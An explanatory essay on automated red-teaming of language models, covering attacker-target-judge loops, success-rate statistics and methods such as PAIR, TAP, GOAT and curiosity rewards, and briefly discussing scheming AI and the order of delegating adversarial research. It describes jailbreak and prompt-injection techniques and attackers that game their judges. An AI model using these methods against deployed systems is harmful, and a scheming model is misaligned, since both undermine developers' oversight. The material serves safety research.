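# Automated red-teaming of language models by other language models, and what it shows about the order in which adversarial work is delegated

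## What automated red-teaming is and why the order of delegation matters

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before others do. In automated red-teaming, a language model writes the attacks instead of a person, and the target is usually a language model too. Developers began using this method in 2022, and by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported automated attackers that outperformed human testers in specific comparisons.

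*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to American military simulations during the Cold War in the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary while a blue team defended and made repairs. The practice spread to computer security, airport security and eventually AI, where the term's meaning loosened. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In practice, according to *How to improve AI red teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, testers may simply learn what the model must not do and then try one prompting strategy after another. Verma and colleagues compare benchmark testing to running the tests a program already has, and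 red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

### Attacker, target and judge

Automated red-teaming is a loop with three roles. The attacker writes an input, the target answers it, and the judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) gives all three roles to models to study unfaithful answers, a fairly harmless subject. Its attackers have no access to the target's inner workings and no human-labeled examples, and a panel of models judges each answer.

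Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant and forbids it to give away the ending of any detective novel. The attacker starts by asking outright who the murderer is. The assistant declines, and the judge, which has the plot and the shop's rule, records a failed attack. The attacker receives the reply and the verdict, then asks for a quiz, with answers, for a reading group that has finished the book. The assistant writes the quiz, the answer key names the murderer, and the judge records a success. The shop can now add this exchange to the examples on which it trains the next version of the assistant.

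The quiz request is a very mild jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. If the assistant also read customer reviews, an attacker could hide an instruction in a review and wait for a customer to ask about the book. That would be a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, to make it act against its user.

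### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report the result of such a test as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, that the judge counts as successes. The two rates can differ widely. For example, if an attacker makes 20 attempts on each of ten novels, and ten of the 200 attempts get an ending revealed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per test case is 10% if all ten successes involve the same novel and 100% if each involves a different one.

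Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios broken at least once. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 prompt-injection attempts on Fable 5.1 in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally weak and the attempts independent, each scenario would have had less than a one in a hundred million chance of surviving 200 attempts. Nine survived, so the weakness was very uneven. With an extra filter that checks incoming material for planted instructions, the success rate per attempt fell by 78%, to 2.05%, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only 42%, to 18. The number of broken scenarios should probably matter more to a customer who expects an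 attacker to keep trying.

Both figures depend on the attacker and the safeguards as well as on Fable 5.1. A stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. The target also included safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. In the first test, these classifiers sent 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

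The gap follows from simple arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts. They took the number 392 from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method had drawn 392 answers to each forbidden question and kept the most promising, while the second had drawn only one.

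Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repetition without a jailbreak. They asked Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, 160 supposedly forbidden questions 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, which used a different judge, had reported 88% for the best method on the same model. A high success rate per test case can therefore come from an effective attack or just from many attempts, so any reported rate needs to include the number of attempts.

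### Six tasks

Red-teaming bundles together several jobs, and a developer can hand some of them to a model while people keep the rest. Six will matter here:

1. Choosing what harm to test. The bookshop's owner decided that endings matter.
2. Writing the attack, which means turning that choice into an actual input.
3. Judging the result.
4. Revising after failure, as when the attacker dropped the direct question and asked for a quiz.
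5. Inventing new attack methods. A method covers many cases: the discovery that the assistant guards its prose but not its answer keys would work for every novel in the shop.
6. Using the results to train a defense.

It is easy to test for the wrong harm. One of the 160 questions in the repetition experiment asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a usage policy forbids, so a model that answers it has not failed. Coverage is also difficult, because people who choose their own targets tend to pick familiar ones. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study with 225 human attackers and 8,360 dialogues, therefore used a program to assemble each attacker's instructions. These specified which rule to break, how aggressively, in what kind of use and, for hate speech and stereotypes, against which demographic group. The attackers picked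 the topic and wrote the messages, and other people judged the dialogues. For later work, *STAR* suggests a hybrid in which automated tools explore the space of prompts while people define the risk areas and handle the edge cases.

Deciding whether an attack succeeded takes judgment, and both human and automated judges disagree. In *STAR*, annotators who belonged to the group under attack found the hate-speech rule broken in 50% of cases, and annotators from outside it in 41%. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two Llama models. One human annotator, the paper's first author, counted successes in 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's. The automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker. Some of the differences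 came from errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs. Others came from different ideas of what counts as harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some judges counted it as a success and others treated it as parody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model.

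A judge's errors can also distort a comparison between two targets. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, the true success rate is 50% for both systems and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

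### The human baseline

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, gives a detailed record of the work before models took over parts of it. It covers 38,961 attacks written by 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers talked with an AI assistant on topics of their own choosing and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the attack two chances to succeed and produced training data. At the end of the conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

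The assistant ran on models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and four types. The first was a plain language model. The second was given 14 helpful, honest and harmless sample conversations to imitate. The third used rejection sampling, which meant it drafted 16 replies and showed the two that a separate scoring model ranked least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies the scoring model rates highly. Anthropic had built the scoring model from the workers' own choices, so the sixth task, training a defense, was already part of the study.

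Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew; the other three types showed no trend. Models given sample conversations were not clearly harder to attack than the plain models. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack overall, often because its answers were evasive, although RLHF matched it at the largest size. These results depend on the scoring model's ratings, and the RLHF models had been trained to score well on that same model. The workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any type. People also did not agree especially well on which attacks had succeeded. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among the four raters was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

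The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Paying by the set rewards speed, and some workers reused one template, asking for insults with a different target and first letter each time. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. Nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, though the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff also found a class of attacks, based on role-play, that the published collection lacks. Some workers asked for weapon or drug instructions but showed no sign that they could tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

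The work also meant reading unpleasant material for hours. Anthropic warned workers beforehand, told them to stay within their own tolerance and encouraged breaks. The reviewers had to read conversations they hadn't started, so they got hourly pay, previews that let them skip a transcript, and a shared chat channel with the researchers. In a survey, they rated "upset" at 0.31 and "attentive" at 1.73 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings are somewhat reassuring, but they come from 49 optional responses by 15 reviewers, and none came from the much larger group who wrote the attacks.

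Ganguli and colleagues called fully manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow, and pointed to a study from the same year in which a language model wrote the test questions. People were still doing this work in September 2026, when Anthropic listed adversarial testing among the jobs for which it engages crowdworkers.

### The proposal to hand over adversarial work late

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, including safety research, so developers have to choose an order of delegation, the order in which they hand different kinds of research to AI systems. One proposal treats adversarial work separately from other research. Adversarial work produces ways to defeat a safeguard, monitor or security measure. The concern is that an AI system might be scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding this from its overseers. Red-teaming, security work and some alignment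 research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) exercise reasoning that a scheming system would also use. A developer might therefore automate other research first and keep adversarial work away from any untrusted model, meaning one that the developer cannot yet rule out is scheming.

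## 2022: a language model writes the test questions

In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind gave a language model one part of the adversarial work, writing the test questions. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes their attack on a chatbot made from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, using only a prompt. This hand-written text came before each conversation, described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant, and included a sample conversation. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt.

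Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the research, explained this pairing to Daniel Filan (2022) in the podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. A good attacker needs a lot of knowledge about its target, and a model that attacks itself already has that knowledge. In one test, for example, the attacker asked for an email address that the target had memorized.

The judge was a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, which Perez and colleagues trained to recognize offensive replies. Its training data came from 5,784 dialogues collected for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), in which crowdworkers tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The judge estimated the probability that a reply was offensive, and a probability of 0.5 or higher counted as a success. It matched the human labels 84.5% of the time,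 so the successes below include some false alarms.

### Four ways of writing questions

Each method produced questions that could open a conversation. The target answered each question once, so the success rate per attempt equals the rate per test case. Perez and colleagues scored 2,598 questions from each method for the comparison because the crowdworkers' dialogues contained that many opening questions.

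The simplest method was zero-shot prompting, which gives a model a task without examples. The prompt was the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and Gopher continued the list. The prompt did not mention offense, and most of the questions were small talk about work, school, family and hobbies. Still, 18,444 of the 500,000 different questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The full set was about 13 times as large as the crowdworkers' collection from Ganguli and colleagues.

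Few-shot prompting puts examples into the prompt. Perez and colleagues drew theirs from the zero-shot pool, five questions at a time, strongly favoring questions that had elicited offensive replies. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. The success rate doubled to 7.7%, and the questions were almost as varied as before.

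For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the attacker on 90% of the 18,444 successful questions. They made only one pass through the data, to keep the attacker's questions varied. The attacker then succeeded 8.7% of the time.

Reinforcement learning started from this fine-tuned attacker. The attacker wrote a question, the target replied, the judge scored the reply, and training made high-scoring questions more likely. Irving told Filan that the team reused its code for training models on human preferences, with little tuning. The success rate was 13.9%, 27.7% or 42.3%, depending on a setting called w, which the next part explains.

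| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher means more alike) | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, w = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, w = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
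| Reinforcement learning, w = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Self-BLEU measures how much of a question's wording also appears in its closest match among 1,000 questions from the same source. Three other measures of variety ranked the model's methods in the same order.

### Why success costs variety

In simplified form, the reinforcement learning run looks for the attacker p that maximizes

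(1 − w) × E[−log(1 − r(x, y))] − w × KL(p, p₀)

The first term is the reward, where x is a question from the attacker, y is the target's reply, r(x, y) is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive, and E means the average over many questions and replies. The reward is about 0.7 when r(x, y) is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99, so it keeps growing as r(x, y) approaches 1. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3, which kept the attacker writing questions.

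The second term penalizes drift. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It averages log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the attacker's questions, so a question that comes up ten times as often as before contributes about 2.3. The starting point p₀ is the fine-tuned attacker rather than the original Gopher, so it had already learned from successful questions. The weight w sets how much reward is needed to justify a given amount of drift.

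Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is necessary. If only reward counts, the best possible attacker writes the single highest-scoring question every time, or picks among several that tie. This would happen even with a perfect judge and an exhaustive search, because the objective gives no credit for variety. With the penalty, the best attacker has an exact formula:

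p*(x) = p₀(x) × e^(R(x)/β) / Z

R(x) is the average reward for question x, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the strength of the penalty for drift, which equals w/(1 − w) in the objective above.

An invented example shows how sensitive the result is to β. Suppose the attacker starts with 100 questions and asks each equally often. One gets an offensive reply 80% of the time, nine get one 40% of the time, and the other ninety get one 5% of the time, so the overall success rate is 8.9%. An offensive reply earns a reward of 1 and any other reply earns 0. With a strong penalty, β = 0.5, the best question's share of the output grows from 1% to only 4%, and the success rate rises to 13.6%. With a weak penalty, β = 0.1, the success rate rises to 71.5%, but the best question makes up 82% of the output. Two questions drawn at random are then identical 68% of the time, compared with 1%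 at the start.

The real attacker behaved in much the same way. When w fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the success rate tripled to 42.3%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on what someone would do if nobody could see them. The 2,598 questions produced about 1,100 failures, but a developer who fixed the chatbot's answers about invisibility might well remove most of them. The same number of zero-shot questions would produce fewer than 100 failures, but the developer would probably learn more from those.

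A small replication, *No Offense Taken* (2023), found a similar trade-off with an attacker based on GPT-2 Large, a far smaller model. Few-shot prompting succeeded 14.7% of the time, fine-tuning on the few-shot questions raised this to 42.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 68.9%. Self-BLEU rose from 39 to 51 to 59 across the same three methods. When training began from zero-shot questions instead, reinforcement learning raised success only from 3.7% to 4.2%, apparently because it needs enough successful questions to learn from.

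### How the questions compared with people's

With w = 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as successful and as varied as the crowdworkers'. This is weaker evidence of equal skill than it seems, because the attacker trained against this target and this judge, while the crowdworkers had been trying to provoke other chatbots. The crowdworkers could also use a whole conversation, but the comparison included only their opening questions, some of which just asked how the bot was doing.

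The finding that the model and the crowdworkers discovered different things is more convincing. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases that most reliably marked an offensive reply, and 37 of them never appeared in the crowdworkers' data. More than a third of the crowdworkers' questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. The model's questions therefore exposed more cases of the chatbot being offensive without provocation. For example, when asked what its dream life looked like, the chatbot replied that if it told, it would have to kill the person asking.

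### Leaks, bias and long conversations

The half-million zero-shot questions were also used to test for leaked training data. A short program flagged any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with Gopher's training text, and it found 1,709. In 821 of them, the passage occurred only once in the training text, so a passage could leak without being repeated there. One reply copied its list of favorite books from someone's blog post.

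To look for contact details, the researchers changed the heading of the list so that Gopher wrote questions asking for a phone number. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained one. The chatbot gave out 479 different numbers from its training text, including about 200 helplines, and in one case presented a hospital's number as its own. With similar headings, it gave out 749 email addresses from its training text, some of them private. It also gave one US Social Security number that may be real and one home address, which was made up.

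Some harms show up only across many replies, such as speaking worse of one group than another. Gopher generated 10,000 group names from a list of 31 groups. It also wrote 100,000 question templates with a blank for the group, modeled on 20 of the crowdworkers' offensive questions. The chatbot spoke well of Jainists and Sufi Muslims and often spoke offensively of white men. Perez and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's own prompt tilted it toward minorities whose values matched the prompt. The method found groups that no researcher would have listed, but these included gnomes and people who like brunch, so Perez and colleagues recommend that people review what it finds.

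Finally, the attacker held conversations of up to eight turns with the target. In one version, it was prompted to provoke the chatbot subtly. Across 4,000 conversations per method, offensive replies tended to become more common as an adversarial conversation went on, and another was more likely after a run of offensive replies. Perez and colleagues conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies and that a chatbot should end such conversations early. That may be right, but some conversations may also have been more provocative from the start, which would produce the same pattern.

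### The risk of misuse

Perez and colleagues warn that outsiders could use the same method to attack commercial models automatically and at scale. A developer has to defend against every attack, while an outsider needs only one to succeed. Outsiders may also look for harms that the developer's classifier can't detect, such as misinformation if it was built to detect hate speech. And because attacks that work on one model often work on others, outsiders can prepare them on a different model.

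The paper also lists advantages for the developer. It can limit how many questions its customers send while running as many tests as it can afford. It has the training data, so it can tell whether a phone number in the model's output was leaked or invented. It can use the model to attack itself, and it knows more about the model's likely weak spots. Most importantly, it can find and fix failures before release. Several of these advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because outsiders can then run it without limits and use it to attack itself.

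### What people still did

The model wrote the questions, but people chose every harm and wrote every list heading, typically after a few minutes of trial and error. They also built the judges and had to notice when one went wrong. The offensiveness judge at first flagged the attacker's questions 3.5 times as often as it should have. In its training data, the human always spoke first and was usually the rude one, so the judge had learned to treat odd-numbered turns as more likely to be offensive. The researchers fixed this by putting "Hello" in front of each question before scoring it.

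Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, argue that this kind of red-teaming leaves out the hard part, which is building a classifier that recognizes the failure. A developer who already had one could simply filter out the failures, and a poor one misleads the attacker. When they used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 state falsehoods, with a judge trained on an existing collection of true and false claims, the attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense that the judge reliably labeled false. The attack worked better after people had labeled 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither, although two annotators gave the same label only 60.5% of the time.

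When Filan asked a similar question, Irving answered that the judge can be imperfect as long as it misses few failures, because people can check what it flags. This seems right for insults, which people recognize easily. In DeepMind's announcement of the work, Perez and colleagues said they also hoped to use the method later to look for inner misalignment, in which a model learns aims that its developers did not intend. A judge for that would be much harder to build, and its work would be harder for people to check.

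People also worked out what the failures meant. They found that the chatbot's joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in the training text, so developers could delete it there rather than just block it with a filter. Perez and colleagues proposed such repairs but left most of the work for later. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022) describes using zero-shot questions from another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, to help train the chatbot Sparrow. Adding adversarial material to the training made Sparrow break its rules less often, but the comparison pooled questions from people and models, so it is unclear how much the model-written ones contributed.

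By later standards, this was a weak attacker. Except in the conversation test, it wrote one question and could not read the reply and try again. The attacker described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), by contrast, reads each response and adjusts its next attempt. The 2022 target also stayed frozen throughout, and Irving called the arrangement a "very primitive" form of self-play. With the same few-shot settings, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher succeeded 9.8% of the time as the attacker, compared with 7.7% for the full-size model, and the smaller model's questions were more varied.

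## 2023 to 2024: attackers that adapt, and attackers trained for variety

The 2022 attacker usually wrote one question and didn't see the target's reply. Its most successful version also kept asking nearly the same question. Over the next two years, researchers worked on both problems, mostly in separate projects. Some prompted a model without special training to read each reply and revise its attack. Others trained attackers with a reward for variety.

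### PAIR: revising after a refusal

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave a model the task of revising a failed attack. Their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), is a loop:

1. The attacker, whose instructions name one forbidden request, writes a prompt.
2. The target answers.
3. The judge decides whether the answer gives the forbidden help.
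4. If it doesn't, the attacker gets the answer and the verdict, notes what to improve and writes a new prompt.

Only the attacker has access to earlier rounds. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so a successful attack is a single message that works by itself.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops for each request, with up to three prompts per loop, for a maximum of 90 attempts. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model, and the 100 requests came from a public collection called JailbreakBench. PAIR got forbidden help on 88% of the requests from Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, 73% from Google's Gemini Pro, 51% from GPT-3.5 and 48% from GPT-4. It largely failed against Llama 2 (4%) and two Claude models (3% and 0%). Successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average. GCG, an earlier method that searches for a string of characters using the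 target's internal numbers, needed about 256,000 queries per request.

It is less clear how much the revising helped. Most successes came on a loop's first or second prompt, and longer loops added little. Beyond 50 prompts the attacker did worse, because it got stuck repeating itself. Many fresh starts could produce a similar success rate without any learning. An independent 0.7% chance of success per attempt would break about 47% of test cases within 90 attempts. The number of attempts also affects the comparison with people. Ten popular jailbreak templates that people had shared online averaged a 3% success rate against GPT-4, but each template got one try per request.

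People still did much of the creative work. They wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker, each using a different style of persuasion, and included example attacks. Role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. In a separate test on the same target, removing the examples cut the success rate from 93% to 76%, while removing the notes on what to improve cut it only to 87%. Chao and colleagues thought better-defended models such as Llama 2 and Claude might need more manual work on the instructions.

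GPT-3.5 had the lowest success rate of three attackers against Vicuna, at 69%, compared with 78% for Vicuna itself and 88% for Mixtral. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was hindered by its safety training and by trouble producing the required format.

The judge was Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier from Meta. On 100 examples labeled by three experts, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 7% of the other replies. The missed jailbreaks suggest that PAIR's true success rates were higher than reported. False positives could have inflated the reported rates, since a 7% chance of error on every reply would make a false success almost certain within 90 attempts. But Llama Guard counted none of Claude 2's roughly 9,000 replies as a success, so it must rarely have misclassified plain refusals.

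### TAP: many drafts, fewer queries

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a branching search called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every surviving prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards any that have strayed from the original harmful request. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a success and ends the search. Otherwise, the ten best prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds.

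In the bookshop example, one variation might ask for a quiz, another for a study guide and a third for a list of similar novels. The evaluator would drop the request for a list before it reached the assistant, because even a perfect answer would not name the murderer.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both.

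| Target | PAIR: requests broken | PAIR: average queries | TAP: requests broken | TAP: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

PAIR's 60% against GPT-4 is higher than the 48% above because the requests, judge, attacker and version of GPT-4 all differed. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when both papers use the same method and name the same target.

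TAP gives better evidence than PAIR that an organized search beats repetition alone. Without branching, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the simpler search up to 40 times and used more queries than with full TAP. Without the check that removes prompts that have drifted to harmless subjects, the rate was 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. These extra queries didn't help because the drifted prompts could take all ten places in the next round.

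TAP's evaluator, itself a model, still decided whether an attack had worked, but it also screened drafts before the target saw them. Even when Llama Guard checked the target's answers and replaced those it flagged as unsafe with refusals, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with GPT-4 and 96% with GPT-4o. That is less surprising given how many jailbreaks Llama Guard missed in the test by Chao and colleagues.

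### GOAT: attacks as ordinary conversation

PAIR and TAP both look for one effective message, but most people don't use chatbots that way. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, that imitates a user who rephrases, asks for more detail and tries tricks found online. GOAT talks with the target for up to five turns, with the earlier turns kept in the target's context.

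The attacker was a helpful-only model, trained to answer every request, safe or not, but not trained in red-teaming. Its instructions described seven techniques from human testers and published research, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Before each message, the attacker wrote down its observations about the last reply, how close it was to its goal and which technique to use next. The target received only the message. GOAT used no judge during the conversation, so the attacker assessed its own progress. A separate model scored the replies afterward.

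Pavlova and colleagues allowed ten conversations for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests and counted a request as broken if any reply in any of them was unsafe. GOAT succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, 88% against GPT-4 Turbo and 85% against Llama 2 7B. PAIR and TAP had almost always failed against Llama 2. The number of attempts can't explain the difference, because GOAT received at most 50 replies per request and PAIR up to 90. However, GOAT also used a different judge and an attacker model that was less likely to refuse, so the conversation format may explain only part of the difference.

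A fairer test compared GOAT with Crescendo, an earlier method that starts with a harmless conversation and gradually escalates. Both used the same attacker model and at most five messages per conversation, and GOAT did better against all five targets. GOAT usually opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a wider mix of techniques in later turns.

GOAT let a language model choose and combine attack techniques, but people still had to discover them. They could add a new one by describing it in plain language, without retraining the model. Pavlova and colleagues present this as a division of labor in which the system repeats known attacks at scale and human testers look for new areas of risk.

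### Curiosity: a reward for novelty

Unlike a prompted attacker, which depends on what people put in its instructions, a trained attacker can find things nobody told it about. But training can easily narrow the search, as it did with the 2022 attacker. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue that nothing in the 2022 objective encouraged the attacker to look for new questions. A stronger penalty for drift brought more variety but fewer successes, and no setting they tried gave both.

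Their attacker maximizes the average of

R(y) − β × KL − λ₀ × log π(x) + λ₁ × B₁(x) + λ₂ × B₂(x)

The first two terms, the judge's score for the reply y and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, are familiar. In the third, π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes question x, so an unlikely question gets a higher reward, which keeps the attacker more random. The last two terms reward novelty. B₁ falls when the wording of x overlaps with earlier questions, and B₂ falls when x is close to them in meaning, as measured by embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. The λ weights set how much each term counts.

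The novelty terms compare each question with everything the attacker has written during training, so the reward for a question falls as the attacker repeats it. Suppose the judge scores one question 0.9 and a very different one 0.7. Without a novelty term, the attacker earns more by repeating the first. If each earlier copy takes 0.01 off the reward, the first question earns 0.69 after 21 copies, and the attacker gains more by switching. The drift penalty can't do this, because it applies to the hundredth copy of a question just as it does to the first.

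Hong and colleagues used a tiny attacker, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In one test it added a few words to unfinished movie reviews, and the target, also GPT-2, continued the text. The curious attacker provoked about as many toxic continuations as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more variety. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it produced both more successes and more variety, perhaps because successful questions were harder to find there. Making the attacker's output more random, either by raising the sampling temperature or by using the third term alone, did not come close to matching the full method.

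In the most striking result, the attacker found 196 questions that drew replies judged toxic from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had reported as giving no toxic replies on a standard test. Hong and colleagues print four of these replies. One says that a medical career is not realistic for a language model, and the judge rated it 94% likely to be toxic. Another says that college football is not a real activity (51%). These replies are odd and sometimes rude, but few readers would call them hateful. The result is therefore weaker than it looks, because at least some of the 196 questions seem to have exposed a weakness in the judge.

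### OpenAI: varied goals first, then varied attacks

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI released late that year, splits the problem in two. One model lists many different goals, and another learns to write attacks that achieve them. The goals don't need to work as attacks, so simple prompting is enough to produce them.

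Each goal comes with its own test of success. For prompt injections, GPT-4 Turbo wrote goals, such as getting the target to urge the user to exercise every day, and a yes-or-no question for a judge model to answer about each one. The reward was the judge's probability of "yes". Prompt injection needs these separate tests because no general classifier can recognize success. Advice to exercise is a fine answer to a question about health, but it means the attack has worked if the user wanted a summary of a web page about tax. For jailbreaks, a model extracted the goals from conversations in which people had tried to provoke an earlier assistant, and the reward averaged the result of the goal's own test with the score from OpenAI's moderation classifier.

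The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal, five in training and ten in testing. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and from the second attempt on it earns more for being different from the closest of them. Simply rewarding difference would invite two shortcuts, and Beutel and colleagues blocked both:

- An attacker can make a message look new by adding irrelevant text, so long messages earn less.
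- An attacker can change the subject and keep the same trick, as if it asked the bookshop's assistant for a quiz about each novel in turn. The method therefore removes the part of each embedding that varies with the goal and compares only what is left, which should mostly reflect style and tactics.

The total reward multiplies the scores for success, difference and length, so one low score makes the total low even if the others are high. On the first attempt, a score for staying close to an example attack replaces the difference score. Ignoring length, an attack that scores 0.9 for success but 0.1 for difference gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. If the scores were added, the two rewards would be nearly equal, at 1.0 and 1.1.

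Beutel and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. They left out safety training, because the attackers might otherwise have refused the work. These are the jailbreak results, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs for each trained attacker:

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
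| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| A reward for each goal | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, over several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but its attacks were seven times as diverse overall and almost ten times as diverse in style. That seems worthwhile for a developer who wants training data, since near-copies of one attack add little. Results varied a lot between runs, especially for the curiosity reward, whose success rate had a reported spread of ±42 points. The curiosity reward's attacks also looked fairly uniform to human readers, despite better diversity scores.

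The table counts an attack as successful if the moderation classifier flagged the reply, whether or not the attacker achieved its assigned goal. When tested against those goals, the two attackers that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, and the single-attempt version 15%. They had learned to earn most of their reward from the moderation score and largely ignored the goals.

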